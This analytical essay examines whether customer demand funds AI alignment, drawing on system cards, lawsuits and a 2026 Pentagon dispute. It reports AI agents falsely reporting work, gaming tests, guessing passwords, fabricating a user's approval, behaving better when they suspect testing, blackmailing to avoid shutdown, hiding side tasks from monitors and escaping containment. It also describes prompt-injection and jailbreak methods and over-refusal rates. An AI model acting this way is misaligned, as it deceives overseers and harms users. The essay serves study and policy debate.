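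Homework is a better example of a harm that families don't sue over. OpenAI advertised reminders that would steer teenagers away from copying answers and towards a tutoring mode. In the institute's tests with the tutoring mode switched off, the reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before the launch. A reminder that a teenager can ignore reduces engagement very little, whereas refusing to do the homework might send the teenager to a rival.

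ChatGPT sometimes made routine requests for feedback even during testers' conversations about a crisis. Deep into a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, it asked which of two replies the user preferred. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into another conversation, about disordered eating. OpenAI could cheaply prevent this by switching off such requests whenever its crisis detector is triggered.

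Some cases would be hard to prevent by filtering for explicit danger. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer, in conversations full of talk about "flourishing". If his account is right, the warning signs would have been in how a philosophical discussion developed, and a developer would have to train the model to detect when such a conversation is becoming dangerous.

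The lawsuits have probably made ChatGPT and Character.AI safer, but they give developers a more reliable incentive to add safeguards than to make them work. A company can show a court that it offers parental alerts, but outsiders need to send thousands of prompts to find out how often the alerts arrive, and the institute that did this testing takes money from some of the companies it tests. Requiring developers to publish error rates for age prediction and alerts would make it harder for them to get credit for safeguards that seldom work.

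A developer can avoid a claim of deception by promising less, but claims of negligence or defective design give it a reason to build a safer product. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that Florida accuses OpenAI of deception, negligence and selling a defective product.

This could also affect catastrophic-risk research. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states allege OpenAI gave misleading signs of safety, including an unfulfilled pledge of more computing power for safety research. They also report that Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If the states win on the pledge, developers might take more care to keep such promises, but they might also stop making them.

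## Demand for reliable agents as a source of money for alignment research

A business that runs agents can notice some failures the same day and move its work to a rival developer, whereas a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot costs the developer money months or years later. The business also has more at stake than a chatbot user, because the user can read a bad answer before acting on it, while an agent may already have sent an email or deleted files.

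Many of the faults that drive these customers away are alignment failures. An agent may report work it hasn't done, cheat on the tests that check its code, follow an attacker's instructions, or ignore limits its owner set. It often has the skill to do the job properly, so a more capable model won't necessarily behave better. Developers who want to sell agents therefore have to pay for some research on making models do what people intend.

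### False reports

An agent makes a false claim when its report doesn't match what it did. For example, it might tell a programmer that its code passed every test when it never ran the tests.

The main cost of an unreliable agent to the customer is checking its work. Suppose an agent saves $100 of staff time on each task, a check costs $30, and a false report that nobody catches costs $2,000. If 5% of reports are false, trusting them costs an average of $100 per task, so the customer checks everything and keeps $70 of the saving. If only 0.2% are false, trusting them costs $4 per task, so the customer can skip the checks and keep $96. The more honest agent is therefore worth $26 more per task, and the developer can charge for part of that.

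Anthropic checks for false reports while training its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes software that compares an agent's final report with its actions and flags only clear contradictions. On a shared set of training tasks, the software flagged 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6, an older model, and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1. Rates were much higher in another Anthropic test, where Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 65.2%, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

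OpenAI has published a related figure for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The model's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). This rate measures invented information in general, not false reports about the agent's own work.

Fixing dishonesty can make another fault worse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in its code unreported, but somewhat easier to hijack with prompt injection until the company added its other safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks this was probably because Anthropic had removed some training against such attacks after finding that the training encouraged dishonesty.

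Customers also pay mainly for honesty towards themselves. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models because it more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew were false, such as that the moon landing was faked. It did so when it judged the lie fairly harmless. The business that deploys a model usually writes those instructions, and may regard such lies as obedience.

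### Gaming the tests

Developers train coding agents partly by setting them tasks and rewarding code that passes automated tests. An agent can earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by finding the hidden tests or by writing code that handles only the inputs in those tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A customer whose agent does this gets software that passes its tests but breaks when people use it.

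Developers would want to stop reward hacking even if customers never noticed it, because a coding agent that earns rewards by cheating learns to cheat instead of to program. This incentive makes reward hacking one of the easiest alignment problems to fund.

According to Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its attempts at a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempted cheating was far more common. On tasks that the most recent models shared, Anthropic's software flagged it in roughly 20% to 28% of cases for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

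Training on computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen as a person would, went worse. Some tasks began at a login page but gave the model no password, so the training rewarded it for guessing common ones such as "admin". When Anthropic added login pages to tasks that hadn't rewarded guessing, every Claude model it tested guessed every time. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in around 20% of runs.

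Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded hacking or left room for it. It removed those from future training until it could improve them, and added new tasks to discourage hacking. It had missed the flaws partly because it had checked the tasks with older models that weren't capable enough to find them. The audit was expensive quality control as well as alignment work, and Anthropic will probably have to repeat it as models improve.

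Outsiders find higher rates of cheating when they design tasks to tempt the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark of such tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model.

### Hidden instructions

The damage from prompt injection is easy to explain to a buyer. VentureBeat describes an attack on Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor put a file with hidden instructions in a folder of confidential documents. Claude followed the instructions and sent private data out through an Anthropic web address that the product's security settings allowed. A law firm could lose its clients' secrets this way, and its insurance might not cover losses involving AI.

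Developers train models to ignore such instructions and also add filters. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect what an agent reads and a separate classifier that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it. The figures below show how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The safeguards were the probes alone, except in the browser test, which also used the classifier.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attacks without these safeguards | With them |
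|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 2.6% | 0% |

The coding attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts might give them away. Still, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on, so a low average success rate doesn't mean that a persistent criminal will fail.

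Most of the weakness came from a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard that protects outsiders from misuse made the product less secure for the customer, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to fix how its safeguards interact.

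Fable 5.1 did much better on a benchmark of known attacks run by Gray Swan, a security testing company. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and 24% to 53% for most of the others. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a July post that Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than its other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to these attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers plainly think that resistance to prompt injection helps sell their models.

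### Going beyond instructions

An agent oversteps when it does something its owner hasn't authorised, even if it is trying to finish the job. It might delete old files to make room for new ones, or buy a plane ticket when the user only asked about prices. The customer can lose data or money, and may also have to answer for harm to others, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

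In one case from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use, Fable 5.1 needed computing power that another job was using. A check required the user's explicit approval before anything could be deleted, so the model made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and saw no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. But at that rate, a company whose agents produce a million responses a day could see up to 100 such cases daily.

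The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope in OpenAI's tests, an improvement on Sol, which tried to 48% of the time without safeguards. OpenAI says it had to strengthen protections against unauthorised actions to prepare Astra for release. However, Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, still saw the model go out of scope in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. Some of those cases involved simulated attacks on software suppliers.

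### What customers don't test for

A customer's trial can't show whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is checking, because the trial is a check. The experiments on Fable 5.2 suggest that the difference can be large. In one of the environments where the model cheated, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The tests took a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative. But if the pattern holds, a bank might see an agent cheat 7% of the time in a careful pilot, then deploy it and have it cheat 34% of the time.

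Fable 5.2 also misreported some of its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected an error in the grading software. A customer who read only the agent's summary would not have seen the discrepancy, and so would have had no reason to complain.

Anthropic, unlike its customers, can look for signs of this inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the company's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that the card gives little detail on how those choices changed, so readers can't tell how much the audit overstates the model's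 good behaviour.

Customers may even reward changes that make a model harder to oversee. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and Futurum Group attributes this to shorter, more compressed reasoning. A customer who pays by the amount of text may see shorter reasoning as a discount. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was better than every earlier model at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, which few businesses would think to ask about.

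Most customers also can't afford to look for rare behaviour. To be 95% confident of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 tasks, a customer would need to run about 30,000 trials and examine them all. Anthropic's audit uses about 4,100 investigations for each model, and the company admits that the audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together. It also says outside evaluators, not this audit, caught several recent incidents.

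### Does the training carry over?

If customers pay only to fix the failures they can see, how much their money helps alignment depends largely on whether those fixes also improve the behaviour they can't see. The best evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's researchers.

The study began with an embarrassing result from 2025, when Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Some models, including Claude, blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on avoiding harm consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had worked well enough for a chatbot, but Anthropic was now selling agents that use tools.

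The researchers first generated many dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which it behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

They then tried training examples that were much less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. For instance, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around someone's oversight. Claude had no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

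The two methods did equally well on the test. On a separate, broader audit, training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic sold as a product. After Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas, its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

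The reasons in the examples seem to have mattered a lot. Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

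Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if each had first been trained on documents about a different set of rules. Examples of good behaviour alone may therefore not determine what a model learns from them.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that commercial work will also help with larger risks, but whether it does depends on a choice that customers can't see. A buyer comparing blackmail rates would have paid the same for the narrow fix as for the broad one. Anthropic looked for the broad fix because its researchers thought the blackmail was a symptom of a wider problem. The broad fix also turned out to need less data, so a profit-seeking rival could now copy it cheaply, but someone had to pay for the many failed versions that came first.

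The results are limited because Anthropic was studying its own products, mostly its small and medium-sized models, and its researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards when training encourages it. The password guessing supports this expectation, since Anthropic was already using the newer methods when it trained Mythos 5.1, and bad habits from a few flawed tasks still spread to other tasks.

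### Will the market pay for alignment?

Optimists argue that AI must be aligned to be useful, so customers will fund alignment research without meaning to. An agent that a company can leave alone for a week is worth far more than one that someone has to check every hour. As agents take on longer tasks, each remaining fault costs more, and developers have more reason to remove it. Cybersecurity similarly grew into a large industry once break-ins became expensive.

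The history of training on human feedback partly supports this view. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot, which learned to do a backflip after about 900 comparisons. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to make a language model follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying the method to a model the size of GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

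ChatGPT followed within the year. Safety researchers had developed a technique that became essential to a very profitable product, and every large developer has since spent money improving it. But the technique trains models to produce what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them, as happened when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Critics also say that the technique sped up the race to build more powerful AI. Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect was small because simpler methods would soon have produced similar products. He also argued that researchers needed to solve the basic problems before they could work on harder ones. His first claim is plausible, since training on good examples alone already gave much of the benefit, but it can't be tested.

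A second criticism is that developers can present ordinary progress as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by giving each of many models a single capability score, based on general tests, and comparing it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Scores on several popular safety benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, rose closely with capability, so a developer could improve them just by training a larger model. Other measures didn't follow this pattern, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

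By that standard, a lower hallucination rate is weak evidence of spending on safety, because a model with more knowledge will hallucinate less. Resistance to prompt injection is better evidence. With thinking turned on and no probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded 19% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% of the time against the more capable Opus 5. Capability doesn't solve this problem by itself, so the money from customers who want it solved pays for work that might not otherwise happen.

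The more serious objection is that commercial fixes can hide a problem. Blackmail in a test shows researchers that something is wrong with the model. Kutasov and colleagues say that training directly on such cases is risky because it removes this warning while leaving most of the misalignment in place. A developer under pressure to ship a reliable agent has a strong incentive to do this, since the customer sees the fault disappear. Fable 5.2's low cheating rate could be an example. peralice found that the model still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and judged that it misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

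Customers therefore pay for alignment research, but mostly for the part whose effects they see in their own results. That part is substantial, and some of it probably also reduces larger risks. A model that stays within limits on what it is allowed to delete at a bank may also be more likely to stay within limits inside its developer's own research systems.

But reliable agents also speed up that research, because developers use them to build the next models. If customers fund the work that makes agents dependable enough to do most of this building, but fund little study of how agents behave when unobserved, developers could end up relying on them most heavily in the situations that customers have tested least.

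## When customers push against safeguards

Some safeguards protect other people from a developer's customers, and honest customers have to put up with them too. A hospital gains little when a developer stores the hospital's conversations to look for criminals, and a security firm loses time when a filter mistakes its work for an attack. In 2026, paying customers complained about Anthropic storing conversations and blocking requests, and the company had a far more serious dispute with the US government.

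### Keeping conversations to catch attackers

Anthropic had a technical reason for its 30-day storage rule for Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of them, an attacker who sends 300 versions still has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. If the developer can look back over the account's requests and closes it after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18%.

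A developer could catch that attack by keeping a danger score for each request and deleting its text. Scores would help less against espionage or extortion, because each request may look like ordinary IT work and score low.

Regulated businesses disliked the retention rule because a thief can steal stored conversations and a court can demand them. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the conversations. Only a small group of reviewers could open flagged ones, and they couldn't alter the log of what they had opened. But a law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality can't easily rely on another company's internal controls. Some customers supported the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes praise for Anthropic's approach from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, though Anthropic presumably chose which comments to publish.

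Many businesses decided not to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to having nothing stored.

Anthropic's prospectus also discusses Fable's retention problems, as Mowshowitz notes, but the lost revenue is hard to estimate. The company's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, down from roughly 150% in the second, judging by its half-year total. The retention rule may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may weaker models and a seasonal dip. Each percentage point of growth was worth about $117 million that quarter, so if the rule reduced growth by five points, Anthropic lost nearly $600 million in revenue.

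Competition probably made the rule harder to keep. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic adopted a policy in September that lets customers store the records themselves, and OpenAI had introduced a similar one in August.

Anthropic kept the safeguard in a weaker form. When its software flags something under the new system, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers therefore need staff to check the alerts. The system will probably work less well against an attacker who spreads the work across accounts at several companies, because each company's staff would see only part of the pattern.

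For some customers, the safeguard is even weaker for now. Anthropic planned to phase in the new system from the fall of 2026. Until then, it is letting eligible customers use Fable for their own internal work without having their conversations stored. Anthropic's live filters still check all their traffic, and it can withdraw the option if someone misuses the model.

### Blocking legitimate work

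Fable passes suspected hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days* also lists requests involving biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. An engineer testing her own company's login page may use the same words as an attacker. She would then get help from an older model on the task where she most needs it, even though she chose the best one available.

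Average refusal rates understate how often the most affected users are wrongly refused. In early 2025, Anthropic published a test of classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But if one conversation in 100 had been about chemistry or biology, and all the extra refusals had fallen on those, the classifiers would have refused an additional 38% of them.

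Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, which overlaps with a lot of everyday programming, so its average may well be higher. In the prompt-injection test described earlier, the hacking classifier rerouted about 64% of requests. The test was full of real attacks, so that figure doesn't measure wrongful refusals. But security analysts work with real attacks all day, so they could see rates closer to 64% than to 0.38%.

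In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and nothing in the court's record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly when they defended the ban on Anthropic's products.

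Anthropic's main answer to wrongful refusals is Claude Mythos, which is available only to approved partners and lacks Fable's additional safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic therefore judges each customer once rather than every request, which suits a virus laboratory whose research involves thousands of questions that would otherwise seem alarming.

Mythos customers accept more monitoring in return, because Anthropic offers the option of storing nothing only for Fable. This is sensible, since a criminal could do more harm with a stolen Mythos login than with a stolen Fable one. However, vetting probably favours large, well-known organisations. A freelance security researcher may do equally useful work but find it harder to prove.

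Outsiders can't tell how many sales Anthropic has lost by rerouting requests. The safeguard has survived, and Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos when it released version 5.2 of both in November. Vetted access may be part of the reason, because customers with the best grounds for complaint could apply for Mythos instead of demanding a weaker filter for everyone.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

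Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was over contract terms rather than a technical filter. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the military used Claude.

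In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department demanded that the company remove its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

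On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is dangerous, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

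Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said "we are very close here".

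The government's main argument is that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He said an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company didn't object to that use.

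Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

The principle is serious because elected officials and courts are supposed to decide what the military may do, and no commander wants to have to consult a software company during a battle. But it is mainly an argument for buying from another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for payroll does not make the military's software more dependable.

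### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges under each go to a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's opinion in detail.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchasing | A 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing |
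| Who poses a supply-chain risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism, which violated free speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the 2010 law defines the risk more narrowly. Its best point is that although Anthropic can't change a copy of Claude already running on military systems, it shapes each new version through training, and the department will want new versions. But this is true of every AI developer, and in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

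Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law targeted deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For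 now, the designation stands and, according to MeriTalk, stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

### What the refusal cost

The lost $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which took in that much revenue in just over a day in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors was a far greater threat. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 enterprise customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

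Most of that loss probably never happened, because the California court suspended the ban on March 26. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning describes possible losses, and companies tend to word such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic has already lost sales.

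Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because its customers were varied. A developer that earned half its revenue from military contractors might not have survived until the court suspended the ban. Anthropic also had a product the government still wanted. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

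Rivals were more accommodating. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Hegseth had ordered in January that every military AI contract include "any lawful use" wording, so developers that sign new contracts have presumably accepted it. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. But some of those suppliers' employees shared them, and staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

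Anthropic kept both limits, but they apply only to Claude. One developer's refusal prevents a use only if the others refuse too, or if its model is so much better that the customer will accept the limits to keep it. The Defense Department chose to give up Claude, and it can seek another company's model for the uses Anthropic ruled out.

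## Who bears the cost of monitoring and paused training

Anthropic lost a customer through its refusal, but many safeguards use computing power instead. If a developer's stock of chips is fixed, it can take that power from customers, who then get slower answers or tighter usage limits, or from research, which delays its next models. Otherwise, it can rent more chips, which investors pay for when the developer is losing money.

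### The July break-in and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On July 20 the company shut down the service that runs models' code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

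OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Early tests on August 7 had given it a second reason for caution, suggesting that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

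OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Customers probably noticed little at first. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to the Chinese news report *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some internet users quoted in the report suspected that the pause was marketing or a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run, which is hard to rule out from outside the company.

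### What the 20% covers

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses small detectors to read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't.

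OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because a model has to attempt a task before training can reward it. If OpenAI spent $20 billion a year on computing for research, and only a quarter of that went on inference it had to monitor, monitoring would cost $1 billion, or 5% of the research computing bill.

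The monitoring system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all inference with tools. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth more than $600 at API prices. If all that work ran on Astra, monitoring it would cost about $120 more per researcher per day at the same prices.

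Constantin (2026) writes in the summary of *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring. OpenAI's own post doesn't mention billing, so the claim needs better support. It is still plausible, because a training run has no customer to bill.

Even if OpenAI firmly promised not to charge for monitoring, it could recover the money through its general prices or by giving paying users less computing for the same fee. For now, investors are probably covering much of the cost, since the company's losses are larger than its revenue.

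### Where the freed processors went

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, most of the processors taken off it moved to other models, according to the company's September 6 post. In the week after August 7, the number assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that for every 100 processors in use, about 15 left Astra and 13 of them moved to other models.

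OpenAI says this fits its researchers' reports that they found other uses for the chips. The restriction therefore slowed Astra much more than OpenAI's research as a whole. A regulator who wanted to slow the whole company would have to limit its total research computing, not just its work on one model.

The earlier two-week pause probably set research back more. Reinforcement learning used far less computing after the shutdown on July 20, while teams rebuilt their work within the new restrictions. Most of the Astra computing between then and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements, a brief shift from capability research to safety.

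OpenAI paused again in September. It paused training of its most powerful models after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20 and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Anthropic had also paused some training by then, after saying in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's customers still got new models that autumn, including GPT-6.2 on November 17.

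### Should customers or research pay?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how one AI lab divides its computing power over an 18-month "takeoff period". The period runs from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

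A regulator can move computing power into safety research to minimise the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. New capabilities may arrive at most 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

The danger in any month is:

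danger = (h + k·u) × e^(−S)

- **h** is the monthly risk from having a model of the current capability.
- **k** is the risk from each step up in capability.
- **u** is the speed at which capability advances.
- **S** is the safety knowledge gained so far.

H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower research raises H by leaving people exposed to each level of capability for longer. But it also gives S more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive, and in Gan's baseline this second effect is larger. A unit of safety computing taken from capability research therefore removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

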